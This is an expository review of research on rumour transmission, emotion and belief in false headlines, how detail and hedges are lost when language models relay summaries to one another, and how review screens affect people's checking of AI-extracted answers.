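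The AI label may even have the opposite effect in prose. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged arguments that contained logical fallacies, and they trusted the arguments more and rated them higher when they were labelled as human-written rather than AI-written. The experiment measured ratings, whereas the teachers had to replace a grade, and Gaube and colleagues' study of radiologists shows that people don't always reject advice they rate poorly.

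Like grades, AI-written prose can be too harsh or too lenient. An AI-drafted reply can tell a healthy patient to go to hospital or a sick one to stay at home, and an AI reviewer can criticise a sound argument or praise a bad one. If strictness does make an AI look competent, people may be too quick to accept its false alarms and unfair criticisms. An experiment could test this by planting both kinds of error in the same drafts and labelling each draft at random as written by a colleague or an AI.

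## Rumour studies from wartime to the present

The teachers in Goulas and colleagues' experiment graded alone, so the mistakes they left uncorrected did not spread. But many false claims do spread, because people who believe them, and some who doubt them, pass them on. Psychologists began to study how such claims spread closely in the Second World War, when governments feared that rumours would damage morale. A rumour is an unverified claim that people pass on, so it may turn out to be true.

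After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Americans told each other that their fleet had been wiped out and that Washington was hiding the losses. President Roosevelt denied these rumours in a broadcast on 23 February 1942. Three days earlier, the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman had asked about 200 college students whether the losses were greater than the official report stated, and 68% said they were. Two days after the speech, they asked a similar group the same question. About two thirds of those who had missed the speech still thought the losses were greater, compared with about 44% of those who had heard or read it.

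The speech may have changed fewer minds than these figures suggest, because the students who followed it may have already trusted the president more. People also had some reason to doubt a government that was censoring the news. Allport and Postman described this episode in a 1945 paper and developed their ideas in a 1947 book, *The Psychology of Rumor*. Schramm reprinted the paper in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1954).

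### Retelling a picture

Real rumours are hard to trace from person to person, so Allport and Postman made artificial ones. They projected a picture on a screen and had someone describe about 20 of its details to a volunteer who couldn't see it. The volunteer repeated the description to a second volunteer, who repeated it to a third, and so on through six or seven people. Psychologists call this method serial reproduction. More than 40 groups took part, including students, soldiers, hospital patients, police officials and schoolchildren.

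About 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings, most of them early on. Allport and Postman called this shortening "levelling". It slowed once the story was short enough to memorise, and the last two versions were usually more alike than any earlier pair.

"Sharpening" is the emphasis given to the details that survive retelling. In one group, the unusual word "remonstrating" lasted through the whole chain while more important details were lost. In other groups, people described a train standing at a station as moving, or one large figure in the picture as four.

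In "assimilation", tellers change details to fit what they expect. One picture showed a Red Cross truck loaded with explosives, but people usually said it carried medical supplies. They also moved a drugstore from the middle of a block to the corner and changed kilometres on a signpost to miles. Another picture showed a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man. In more than half of the experiments with this picture, the final version put the razor in the Black man's hand. Allport and Postman thought a familiar stereotype could produce this switch even in people without personal hostility. Black participants almost always avoided mentioning race.

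Of the three changes, assimilation is the most likely to produce a false claim that the next listener can't detect. The teller replaces an odd detail with a plausible one, so nothing in the sentence seems suspicious. A fluent AI hallucination is hard to spot for the same reason.

The 70% loss probably overstates how quickly people forget details in conversation. Volunteers in the main experiments spoke in front of 20 to 300 spectators and couldn't ask the previous teller questions. Those without an audience gave about twice as many details. Other conditions should have made the stories more accurate than real rumours, because the volunteers had instructions to be accurate, repeated the story immediately after hearing it and had no personal stake in it.

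### Importance times ambiguity

Allport and Postman also proposed what they called the basic law of rumour:

R ~ i × a

R is the amount of rumour in circulation, i is how important the subject is to the people concerned, a is how ambiguous the evidence about it is, and ~ means "varies with". Because the law multiplies i by a, R is zero if either of them is zero. People don't spread rumours about how many pebbles lie on a particular beach, because the number doesn't matter to them, or about when the last train leaves, if a reliable timetable gives the time.

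Because the terms are multiplied, importance also has a larger effect when ambiguity is high. If importance rises from 2 to 4, R rises by 2 when ambiguity is 1 and by 10 when ambiguity is 5. If the terms were added instead, R would rise by 2 in both cases. A proper test of the formula therefore has to vary both importance and ambiguity.

It also needs scales with a true zero, which questionnaires rarely have. Suppose people rate importance and ambiguity on scales that start at 1, so that each rating is one point above the true value. Multiplying the ratings gives

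(i + 1)(a + 1) = ia + i + a + 1

which is partly a sum, and predicts some rumour even when a subject has no importance at all. R is no easier to measure, since it could mean the number of different rumours, the number of people who have heard one, or the number of times people repeat it. Rumours may also reduce the ambiguity that produced them by offering an explanation, so a survey taken afterwards could find too little of it.

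According to Rosnow and Foster, in *The Unravelling of Rumour and Gossip*, Allport and Postman adapted the law from Douglas McGregor's 1938 research on how people make predictions, not from data on rumours, and later researchers found "importance" hard to define. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, in his encyclopedia entry *Rumor*, agrees that the formula contains the important variables but writes that nobody ever demonstrated their exact relationship.

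The evidence for importance on its own is better. In *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, Schachter and Burdick (1955) planted a rumour in a girls' school after the principal had abruptly removed four students from class. The rumour connected the removals with some missing examinations. When the matter was important to the girls, they repeated the planted rumour far more and came up with far more rumours of their own. But the situation was unclear to everyone, and when ambiguity is high, greater importance would increase rumours whether importance and ambiguity are multiplied or added.

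Leon Festinger and colleagues studied a housing project where residents spread a rumour that a community worker trying to set up a nursery school was a communist. Shibutani reports that 62% of residents with children aged one to five had heard it, compared with 28% of the others. The nursery mattered more to these parents, but they probably also talked to each other more, which could explain the difference.

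### Groups that correct what they hear

In 1953 the Dutch psychologist A. Chorus added a third term to the law, the critical ability of the people who hear the rumour:

R ~ (i × a) ÷ critical ability

Doubling a group's critical ability should then halve the amount of rumour. The addition is sensible, but we can't tell skill from suspicion using a single number. A group that dismisses everything it hears would also have few rumours, but it would reject true ones as well as false ones. In signal-detection terms, greater critical ability could mean either better sensitivity or a lower criterion for calling a claim false.

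The sociologist H. Taylor Buckner argued in 1965 that a rumour can become more or less accurate as it travels, depending on how people approach it. *Citizens and conspiratorial anti-science beliefs* describes three approaches. People with a critical stance try to separate true from false, and do so best when they know the subject. People with an uncritical stance seldom reject the rumour but may change it, and people with a transmission stance simply pass it on.

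Stories can stay much more accurate when tellers correct errors. Suppose each teller has a 10% chance of turning a correct story into a wrong one. Without any correction, about 47% of stories that start out correct will be wrong after six retellings. If each teller who hears a wrong version also has a 30% chance of correcting it, only about 24% will be wrong. Even among stories that start out wrong, about 71% will be right after six retellings. Allport and Postman's volunteers had almost no chance to correct errors, because each of them heard one version from one person and couldn't look anything up.

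Soldiers could often check rumours. Theodore Caplow studied rumours among American troops in the South Pacific and found that many grew more accurate as they spread. According to Shibutani, the men tried to verify what they heard, dropped details that officials denied and stopped listening to people who had proved unreliable. Schachter and Burdick found no distortion in the rumour they planted, perhaps because the girls who heard it cared about it and it was short enough to remember.

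These findings are compatible with the picture experiments, which show what happens when people rely on memory alone, but they mean that the 70% loss is a poor forecast for a rumour that people care about and discuss. Real rumours can also grow. Peterson and Gist studied rumours about the murder of a 15-year-old girl and found that people kept adding details about the main suspect, such as his absence from a party at the time of the crime. Each report may get shorter while the number of reports increases.

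Shibutani compared a large number of cases and concluded that people judge rumours carefully when they are only mildly excited, and generally end up with a plausible and fairly accurate account. In a catastrophe or a mob, they accept claims they would otherwise question if those claims fit the prevailing mood.

### Anxiety as well as ambiguity

Allport and Postman thought that people spread rumours partly to explain and relieve emotional tension, but their formula has no term for that tension. Uncertainty and anxiety often occur together, but either can occur alone. Someone may be uncertain about the result of a distant election without being anxious, and a patient who knows she needs an operation may still be terrified.

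In 1973, Susan Anthony tested whether anxiety helps rumours spread. She planted a rumour among high-school students that their school might cut some extracurricular activities, and it spread more among students who scored high on an anxiety questionnaire. But she only measured anxiety and didn't manipulate it, so the anxious students could have differed from the others in some other way, such as how much they would miss the activities.

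In *The effect of state anxiety on rumor transmission*, Walker and Beckerle (1987) deliberately made students anxious. They asked 24 students to retake an examination orally. While waiting, half watched a classmate fail, and the other half reviewed easy sample questions. The students who had watched the failure repeated rumours more eagerly.

This is better evidence that anxiety itself makes people spread rumours, although seeing someone fail would also make the examination seem more important. With about 12 students in each group, a difference would have to be at least roughly 0.85 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so an experiment this small can easily exaggerate the effect. Researchers have since induced emotions in larger experiments on false headlines.

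Ralph Rosnow, whose theory Walker and Beckerle were testing, later replaced Allport and Postman's two conditions for rumours with four: personal anxiety, general uncertainty, involvement in the outcome, and belief in the rumour. His 1991 review attributes rumours to an "optimal combination" of these, which is less precise than Allport and Postman's product and therefore harder to prove wrong. Unlike the original law, however, it allows for differences in how likely two people facing the same ambiguous event are to repeat a rumour about it.

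Rosnow and Foster write that people tend to spread rumours they find credible, but pay less attention to whether a story makes sense when they are very anxious. Either belief or anxiety may therefore partly make up for a lack of the other. *Factors Influencing Rumour Re-Spreading in a Public Health Crisis* examined a rumour about rinsing the mouth with salt water during the COVID-19 pandemic. Among middle-aged and older people, anxiety affected willingness to pass on the rumour partly by affecting how much they believed it. If that is right, the rest of the effect came from people who were more willing to pass it on without believing it more. But as with the teachers' ratings of the algorithm, correlations between a belief and an action don't show which came first.

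### Why people repeat claims they doubt

People may repeat a rumour to find out whether it is true. DiFonzo and Bordia (2007), in *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, describe rumours as shared sense-making, in which people who can't explain a situation alone propose explanations and discuss them with others. In the week after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, some residents said the Allies had sprayed the city with a fine mist of gasoline. Others said, correctly, that the energy had come from splitting small particles. Both explanations were rumours because neither group had good evidence.

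Someone trying to find out whether a claim is true may repeat it as a question. *Rumor, Trust and Civil Society* notes that people often do this hoping someone will confirm it. An office worker who asks a colleague "Did you hear that they're closing our department?" may know less about the closure than the colleague does. The question still spreads the claim, and a count of the people who repeated it would include the worker along with those who believed it.

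In *Problem Solving in Social Interactions on the Internet*, Bordia and Difonzo analysed discussions of 14 rumours in online groups and found that people were trying both to make sense of events and to feel more in control of them. Anxiety-related statements differed between rumours about feared events and rumours about hoped-for ones. The researchers had to infer people's motives from what they wrote.

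A doubtful warning can also be worth repeating because of what would happen if it were true. After floods in 1955, the people of Port Jervis, New York, fled because of a rumour that a dam was about to burst. Suppose a resident thought the rumour had only a 5% chance of being true, but that being caught in a flood would be 100 times as bad as leaving for no reason. She should pass on the warning, because it would be worth heeding at any probability above about 1%. If 5% is the correct estimate for warnings like this, 19 out of 20 of them will be false.

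The same reasoning can lead someone to forward an AI-written health warning that she thinks is probably wrong. Whether this is sensible depends on what the warning tells people to do. Avoiding a food for a week may do little harm, but a patient who stops taking a necessary drug may be in danger.

People also repeat claims to strengthen their relationships. Warning a friend shows concern for her, and telling a good story fills a silence. DiFonzo and Bordia consider strengthening relationships a secondary purpose of rumour and a main purpose of gossip, which they define as evaluative talk about individuals. Shibutani mentions that bored people pass on rumours for entertainment and may openly say they don't believe them.

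Another motive is self-enhancement, or making oneself or one's group look or feel better. One man told a radio programme that he was angry with his boss and had spread a false rumour that the boss had herpes, which lasted for at least two years. In preliminary experiments, DiFonzo and Bordia asked people to imagine situations at work. Those who imagined that their supervisor had broken an unwritten understanding with them were much more likely to say they would spread a negative rumour about the supervisor. These reactions were imagined, but they show why correcting a belief may not stop a rumour, since people may spread one they already know is false, as the angry employee did.

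The Polish students who doubted a dialogue about exercise may have had similar reasons for being willing to share it.

### What a trusted teller changes

People who doubt a rumour often pass it on with a warning, such as "I'm not sure that this is true", but the next person to repeat it may leave the warning out. Listeners who trust the person telling them could be more likely to drop the warning. They could also be more inclined to believe the claim or less inclined to check it. These three effects are easy to confuse because each helps a false claim spread.

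There is direct evidence, including Hovland and Weiss's experiment, that people are more readily persuaded by a source they trust, at least at first.

The evidence that trust reduces checking is weaker. DiFonzo and Bordia write that people discussing a rumour often relax their usual standards for verification and source credibility. But they are describing groups under pressure, and they don't compare trusted tellers with distrusted ones. The soldiers Caplow described listened to people whose earlier reports had been good, which suggests that trust can result from past checking as well as reduce later checking.

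As for the third effect, none of these rumour experiments gave people the same qualified claim from a trusted and a distrusted speaker, then recorded whether they kept the qualification when they repeated it. A listener could plausibly drop "might" because she trusts the speaker, but she could also drop it because the sentence is easier to remember without it.

After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, news media reported as true what the mayor and police chief of New Orleans said about killings and rapes in the city. The officials' statements later proved unsubstantiated. Journalists may have believed the officials, had no way to check their statements in a flooded city, or considered an official statement news in itself. The published stories would look much the same in each case.

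A single experiment could measure how trust in a source affects whether people believe a claim, whether they check it, and how they word it when they pass it on. Each participant would receive a claim such as "The clinic may close in March" from either a trusted or a distrusted colleague, with a link to the clinic's announcement. The researchers would ask how likely the claim was to be true, record whether the participant opened the link, and then have the participant write a message about it to someone else. Comparing participants who believed the claim equally would help show whether trust leads people to drop the word "may" for reasons other than stronger belief.

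Modest increases at each step could combine into a large one. Suppose that 40% of listeners believe an ordinary teller's false claim, 70% of those don't check it, and half of those repeat it without its qualification. Then 14 in 100 listeners repeat it as a fact. If a trusted teller raised the three rates to 60%, 85% and 70%, about 36 in 100 would.

### Chains of language models

A language model can also be a teller. One program may summarise a news report, another may rewrite the summary, and a reader may see only the last version. To study this, researchers have adapted serial reproduction by giving a model a text, then giving its version to a fresh copy with no memory of the earlier steps, and so on. Each copy has the whole of the previous text available as it writes, whereas Allport and Postman's volunteers had to rely on memory.

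In an early study of this kind, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) found that the model they tested tended to preserve the same sorts of content as people do: details that fit gender stereotypes, negative information, and information about social relationships, threats or things that defy ordinary biology. A model could do this without feeling threatened, since it could have learned from human writing that threats are usually worth mentioning. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) mentions another 2023 study, which found a strong bias towards factual information, unlike the pattern in people. Both studies used models that are now old.

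Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains with a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. They wrote a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate three libraries and marked 26 details in it. They told the model to share the important parts with the next AI agent, repeated this step 100 times in each chain, and ran 100 chains.

On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived, or 34%. Most of the loss occurred in the first 20 relays and the text then became stable, the same pattern Allport and Postman found in their experiments. By the end, the article had shrunk to about 50 words. People lost a similar share in only five or six retellings, but they had to remember the story, while the model had instructions to select what was important. Asking the model to rewrite the final version for a human reader restored almost none of the lost details, because they were no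 longer in the text.

Some kinds of detail lasted much longer than others:

| Kind of detail | What happened over 100 relays |
|---|---|
| Name of the city | Survived in every chain |
| Name of the organisation | Survived in 50% |
| Dates | 35% survived |
| Vote count | Survived in 30% |
| Percentages, quotations and durations | Half had gone within about three relays |
| Claims and hedges | Half had gone after one relay |

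Few texts will pass through 100 models, so the last two rows matter more in practice than the final total. If each relay removed half of the remaining hedges, only one in eight would be left after three relays. A reader might still learn that Riverside was going to spend $4.7 million on libraries, but not that a councilman had warned the cost would probably rise.

Ghafouri and Ferrara call this "certainty inflation", because a tentative claim may continue without its qualification, but the count alone doesn't establish that this happened. Claims disappeared as quickly as hedges, so the model may often have dropped the whole sentence about rising costs instead of turning "likely to increase" into "will increase". Either change leaves the reader less informed, but only the change to "will increase" creates a false claim. A count of surviving details also can't easily separate a missing vote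 count from an altered one, so it gives little information about how often the chains introduced errors.

A second study, by Ghafouri and Ferrara, measured stated certainty directly. They wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and had software relay each version 100 times. The originals scored between 2.4 and 7.2 for assertiveness on a scale from 0 to 10. By the end, all ten averaged about 4.4. The tentative versions had risen by 0.5 to 1.8 points, and the confident ones had fallen by 1.3 to 2.6.

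Repeated summarising reduced the range between the most and least assertive versions from 4.8 points to 0.6. Claims therefore ended up sounding similarly certain, though not always more certain than before. This is a problem for readers who use tone to decide what to check, because a speculative finding and a well-established one could reach them in the same moderate tone.

Information about who held an opinion also tended to disappear. In a third study, the text presented three views on how much personal data organisations should collect. After 100 relays, the software detected an average of 0.91 of the three views, and a statement that the choice involved trade-offs remained in only 59% of the texts. The software searched for keywords associated with each view, so it may have missed views that appeared briefly or in different words.

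Ghafouri and Ferrara also had people read either an original text or one that had gone through the chain. Readers rated the relayed versions as more credible and more polished, but remembered fewer facts from them. Poorer recall is partly inevitable when the text contains fewer facts. The higher credibility is harder to explain, because the relayed texts differed in length, structure and tone as well as in what they left out. Readers may prefer clean prose, or they may find less to doubt without hedges and opposing views.

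## Emotional state and the belief and sharing of false headlines

In Walker and Beckerle's experiment, anxious students repeated rumours more readily, but people can repeat a claim without believing it. Researchers have since tested whether emotion also makes people believe false headlines, and they have used "emotion" to mean three different things.

Mood, emotional response and reliance on emotion are different things. Suppose a man who has just argued with his boss reads that a chemical company has poisoned a river. His anger at his boss is a mood, while any anger the headline makes him feel toward the company is an emotional response to the claim. He may also rely on emotion by deciding that the story is true because it feels true, without asking who reported it. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), emotional reactions to news are normal and can be useful,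 but relying on emotion to judge whether a story is true can mislead people.

People often cite studies of mood, reliance on feelings or reactions to headlines as evidence about one of the others. *Belief in False Information*, a literature review by Walke and Nürnberger (2026), lists six studies in which "emotion" was associated with belief in false information. In one, researchers measured moods and told people to rely on their feelings, while another measured reactions to each headline. Listing these studies together makes the evidence look more consistent than it is.

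### Moods that people bring with them

In the first of those two studies, Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020, *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*) asked 409 people how strongly they felt each of 20 emotions at that moment. The participants then rated the accuracy of 20 headlines, half real and half fake, on a scale of 1 to 4.

For 16 of the 20 emotions, people who felt them more strongly gave fake headlines higher ratings and were worse at telling them from real ones. The 16 included pride and enthusiasm as well as fear and hostility. According to the researchers' model, people with the strongest negative emotions would rate fake headlines 2.45 on average, compared with 1.50 for those with the weakest. Ratings of real headlines hardly varied with mood.

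Careless answering could produce much of this pattern. Someone who clicks at random will report middling levels of shame and hostility, which is probably more than most people feel during a survey, and will also rate fake headlines higher than a careful reader would. Martel and colleagues argue against this explanation because people who felt attentive, alert or interested were no worse at telling fake headlines from real ones. But careful participants probably rate themselves high on those three feelings, so random clicking would not raise those scores.

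In *Emotions in misinformation studies*, Lühring, Shetty and colleagues (2024) looked for the same link among 422 people in Austria, who judged 12 true and 12 false news items about COVID-19. None of the original 20 emotions was linked to significantly worse discernment, and feeling inspired was linked to better discernment. The researchers excluded people who rushed through the survey, which may have removed careless participants. They asked about feelings over the past few days, so they could have missed an effect of passing moods. Fewer than one in ten participants placed themselves right of centre, so the sample was politically narrow.

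*Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, another literature review, credits Martel and colleagues with the idea that happy people are more credulous and sad people more doubtful, but they were describing earlier research. In their own data, strong positive and negative moods were both associated with more belief in fake headlines.

### Telling people to trust their feelings

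Martel and colleagues then ran four experiments with 3,884 people in total. They told some participants that emotion leads to good decisions and asked them to rely on it when judging headlines. Others were told the same about reason, and three of the experiments had a control group that received neither instruction. Participants rated headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 6 ("definitely true"). The averages below are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

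| Instruction | Fake headlines | Real headlines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on emotion | 2.32 | 3.53 | 1.21 |
| Neither | 2.20 | 3.51 | 1.31 |
| Rely on reason | 2.23 | 3.55 | 1.32 |

People told to rely on emotion rated fake headlines 0.12 points higher than the control group did. Martel and colleagues call this an increase of about 10%, because the control group's average was 1.20 points above the bottom of the scale. The 10% is a rise in the average rating, not in the number of people who believed the headlines. Most people in every group still thought the fake headlines were probably false.

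Ratings of real headlines did not change significantly. A reader who accepts more false claims but treats true ones as before has lower sensitivity and a slightly higher criterion. For example, if the reviewer of 1,000 claims flagged 55% of the false ones instead of 60%, and still flagged 10% of the true ones, her d′ would fall from 1.53 to 1.41 and her c would rise from 0.51 to 0.58.

The evidence that discernment fell in the emotion group is weaker than the evidence that ratings of fake headlines rose. An overall test of whether the instructions changed discernment fell just short of significance (p = 0.069), although discernment was significantly lower in the emotion group than in either of the other groups. The effect came from the three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. In the fourth experiment, with 1,175 people from another survey provider,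 the instructions made no detectable difference, possibly because participants followed them less closely.

The instruction to go by feelings may also have changed what people meant by their ratings. Someone might report how true a headline feels while privately doubting it. People advised to rely on reason did no better than the control group, perhaps because the control group, by their own account, already used reason a lot (3.90 out of 5, compared with 4.14 among those given the advice).

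### Emotions that a headline provokes

In *Emotion may predict susceptibility to fake news*, Bago, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2022) asked 998 people to judge whether each of 16 headlines was accurate and to choose emoticons showing how it made them feel. People reported an emotion for 69% of the headlines, almost equally often for real and fake ones, so having an emotional reaction gave them almost no clue to whether a headline was false.

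People were much more likely to believe headlines that provoked an emotion. In the researchers' model, the odds of belief with an emotional response were about 3.3 times as high for true headlines and 4.2 times as high for false ones. The gap in belief between true and false headlines was about a sixth smaller with an emotional response (about 1.9 in log-odds, compared with 2.3 without one). People who responded emotionally were mainly more willing to believe headlines, whether true or false (a higher criterion for calling a headline false), and were also modestly less able to tell true headlines from false ones (lower sensitivity).

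This doesn't show that the emotion caused the belief. The belief may come first and produce the emotion, since someone who thinks the story about the poisoned river is invented has little reason to feel sad or afraid about it. To find out, Bago and colleagues tried to reduce people's emotional reactions.

In an experiment with 1,007 people, researchers told one group to hide any feelings they had while reading and another to adopt a detached attitude and try to feel less. The planned comparison with a control group showed no significant improvement in discernment. Hiding feelings appeared to help when tested separately (p = 0.02), so the researchers repeated that part twice, with about 3,000 people each time. They found no benefit either time.

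Across the three experiments, 6,702 people either were told to hide their feelings or were in a control group. The instruction changed the gap between true and false headlines by −0.03 in log-odds, and the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.14 to 0.08. The gap was about 2 in the first of these experiments, so any real improvement must be very small.

This is good evidence against using that instruction to help people judge headlines, but weaker evidence that their emotional reactions don't matter. People can hide anger without feeling any less of it, and Bago and colleagues did not check whether the instruction changed what participants felt. The instruction to try to feel less is a more direct test of whether emotional reactions matter, but only 338 people received it.

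### Anger and anxiety

*The (Null) Effects of Happiness on Affective Polarization* describes an argument from psychology that angry people feel certain about what happened and so analyse information less, whereas anxious people feel uncertain and examine it more closely. If so, anger should make people worse at recognising a deepfake (a fabricated video), and anxiety should make them better. A test of this prediction would also need genuine videos, to distinguish people who are better at recognising deepfakes from people who are more suspicious of all videos.

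Some experimental evidence supports the argument about anger. Martel and colleagues cite work by Bodenhausen and colleagues in which anger made people rely more on simple cues when judging a persuasive message, while sadness made them rely on such cues less. Source credibility is one such cue, so an angry reader may give more weight to a trusted name. However, the work compared anger with sadness, not anxiety.

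Martel and colleagues also describe Weeks's proposal that anger makes people believe false claims that favour their own political side, while anxiety makes them more open to false claims from the other side. In Martel and colleagues' first study, however, feeling hostile and feeling nervous had similar relationships with belief, whichever side a headline favoured.

When Lühring and colleagues measured reactions to individual items, they found nearly the opposite of what the argument about certainty predicts. People who felt more anxious about a false item tended to rate it as more accurate. People more often felt angry after false items than true ones, but often because they had recognised the items as false. When asked for their first thoughts, participants frequently wrote words such as "nonsense" and "fake". Anger was highest among people who were especially good or especially bad at recognising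 false news.

An angry reader may therefore be angry at the company in the story or at whoever made the story up. A questionnaire that measures only how angry she is cannot distinguish the two, although the first suggests that she believes the story and the second that she doesn't. This could also explain why Bago and colleagues found that anger was associated with better discernment only for headlines that went against a reader's political views. The Austrian study found the reverse among people with many false beliefs about COVID-19, who were angrier than others about true news.

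Bago and colleagues mention a South Korean study of COVID-19 claims in which anger was associated with being worse at telling true claims from false ones. Unless researchers induce the emotion themselves, they can't tell how much of any such link comes from people reacting to claims they have already judged.

### Outrage and what people share

Emotion may affect whether people share headlines more than whether they believe them. In Bago and colleagues' first study, people were more willing to share headlines that had provoked an emotion. Emotion did not significantly change how well people distinguished true headlines from false ones when deciding what to share, whether or not the headlines matched their politics. This looks like a greater willingness to share headlines in general, though people may also react more strongly to topics they already like to discuss.

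Outrage gives people a reason to share a story before they have checked it. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, misinformation exploits outrage online, and accuracy suffers. The statement also describes an analysis of more than 125,000 news stories shared by about three million people on Twitter, in which false stories spread farther and faster than true ones, but the emotions they provoked more often were surprise, fear and disgust.

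Records of this kind can show which stories provoke outrage and which ones people share, but not whether outrage caused the sharing, because stories that provoke it may also differ in topic, novelty or who posted them first. An experiment can isolate the effect of outrage by randomly changing how much a story provokes while keeping its factual claim the same.

Xing, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Emotion in Rumour Threads on Social Media*, compared Twitter discussions of rumours with other discussions. They used three existing collections of English-language tweets, the largest of which gave them 2,602 threads of each kind. A language model labelled the emotions in each post. Rumour threads were more negative in all three collections, but by less than 0.3 points on a scale from −3 to +3.

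Xing and colleagues report that negative emotions built up faster in replies to rumours across all three collections. Their figures support this for fear and, less strongly, for sadness, but not for anger:

| Emotion in replies | PHEME | Twitter15 | Twitter16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 20% faster in rumours | 99% faster | 36% faster |
| Sadness | 17% faster | 41% faster | 1% faster |
| Anger | 6% slower | 1% slower | 30% faster |
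| Joy | 25% slower | 7% slower | 27% slower |

Some rumours are true, so these results don't compare true claims with false ones. In PHEME, the largest collection, the opening posts of false rumours were less negative than those of true ones (−0.11 compared with −0.21), and posts about unresolved rumours were the most negative (−0.39). But in Twitter16, false rumours were more negative than true ones. A gloomy or frightened tone is therefore a poor guide to whether a claim is false.

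The emotion labels are also uncertain, because the software often labelled sarcasm as joy. The replies came only from people who chose to post, so the data leave out anyone who shared a rumour without comment or read it and felt nothing.

### Prompts about emotion before sharing

In *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing*, Suzuki and Inaba (2025) tested whether a pop-up message about emotion could stop people from sharing false posts. The 400 participants, all users of X (formerly Twitter) in Japan, saw invented posts about conflict between men and women or between generations, and said whether they would repost them.

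For the false posts designed to provoke strong emotion, participants then saw three pop-ups in random order. One showed a pie chart of the emotions that earlier readers had reported and asked participants to imagine followers who always smile at their posts. Another showed the chart with a warning that the post might be intended to provoke emotion. The third, modelled on a feature of X, showed only the message "Add comment". Participants could repost, quote the post with a comment, or cancel.

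Among those who had said they would repost, 66.3% still chose to repost or quote after the message about smiling followers, compared with 69.8% after the warning and 77.9% after "Add comment". Only the difference between the smiling followers message and "Add comment" was statistically significant. The percentages fit a total of 86 responses for each message, so that difference is about ten responses.

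Suzuki and Inaba also conclude that all three pop-ups reduced sharing, but they had no comparison condition without a pop-up. Everyone in this analysis had already said they would repost, so the rate started at 100% and could only fall. Some people might have changed their minds simply because the researchers asked again and offered a button to cancel.

It is also unclear whether the smiling followers worked by calming people down. Participants also reported significantly less intense emotion after "Add comment", although that message didn't mention feelings. Imagining followers may instead have reminded people that an unpleasant post could annoy their friends, which could stop them from sharing it even if they were just as angry and still believed it.

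Such a reminder might also discourage people from sharing upsetting true news. Suzuki and Inaba did not show the pop-ups with true posts, so we can't tell whether people became more selective or only less willing to share. Participants seemed to have little idea which posts were true. Between 40% and 61% believed each false post, and between 40% and 52% believed each true one. The experiment also recorded what people said they would do, not what they did on X.

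These results are compatible with Bago and colleagues' failure to improve discernment, because a message can give people a reason not to share something without helping them judge whether it is true.

### Stressed and tired reviewers

The headline experiments tested members of the public, who had no draft to correct and no responsibility for the consequences. The results have not been tested on physicians, editors or paid evaluators who review AI output as part of their work, so they may not predict how such reviewers behave when upset, hurried or tired.

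Findings about the emotions a claim provokes probably apply less to reviewers. A false statement that a patient takes a blood-pressure tablet every morning, for example, is unlikely to make her physician angry or afraid. Relying on feeling to judge claims could matter more, since a fluent sentence may feel right to someone who has read 30 notes that day.

A bad state of mind doesn't necessarily make people miss more false claims. In the JudgeGPT study, people answered "fake" more often as they judged more news fragments. A tired physician who did the same would miss fewer errors but flag more true sentences. Or she might sign everything, because correcting a sentence takes more effort than accepting it.

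Researchers could tell these apart by planting errors and using the signal-detection measures that *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* applies to belief in false health claims.

A test of stress would also have to give stressed and calm reviewers the same amount of time. Suppose a note makes 40 claims and checking each one against the recording takes 20 seconds. A physician with four minutes can check only 12 of them, however calm she is. If stressed reviewers had four minutes and calm reviewers had no limit, the test would mostly measure the effect of having less time. Giving both groups four minutes, and recording which claims they checked, would show whether stress makes reviewers check fewer claims or miss more errors in the claims they check.

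## Review screens: source passages, explanations, links, warnings and pauses

A physician with four minutes to review a note of 40 claims can check more of them if each check takes less time. Software can help by showing the relevant source passage next to a claim, or by giving a reason to believe or doubt it. Either can also make her require more evidence before she judges a claim false, so a screen that saves time may make her miss more errors.

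### One answer on three screens

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a study from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared three review screens. The researchers had 162 Americans, recruited online, check 15 answers that a language model had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. To produce the wrong answers, the researchers asked the model for "plausible but incorrect answers" and made sure they matched the right ones in format and detail.

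One article described an attempt to protect the nests of the capercaillie, a rare grouse in Scotland, by giving predators carrion. The right answer for "main finding" was that feeding cut nest predation from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. The wrong answer was that breeding success rose by 35% and predator sightings fell by 70%.

Participants clicked a button beside each answer to open a panel, and each person saw the same kind of panel throughout. Only a third of them had access to the whole article, which they could scroll through or search for a term such as "35%". Another third saw the three paragraphs whose distinctive words best matched those in the question and answer. The rest saw a language model's explanation of why the answer was right or, sometimes, wrong.

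| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence in own judgment (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
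| Sensitivity, d′ (calculated) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Criterion, c (calculated) | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.15 |

The last four rows are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. They are approximate, especially for the explanation group, where a 2% rejection rate means the whole group rejected about 11 right answers.

The difference in overall accuracy was not significant (p = 0.08). But people who read explanations caught far fewer wrong answers than either of the other groups. They made up for it by rejecting hardly any right answers. They were also as confident as the other groups, so asking how sure they were would not have revealed the problem.

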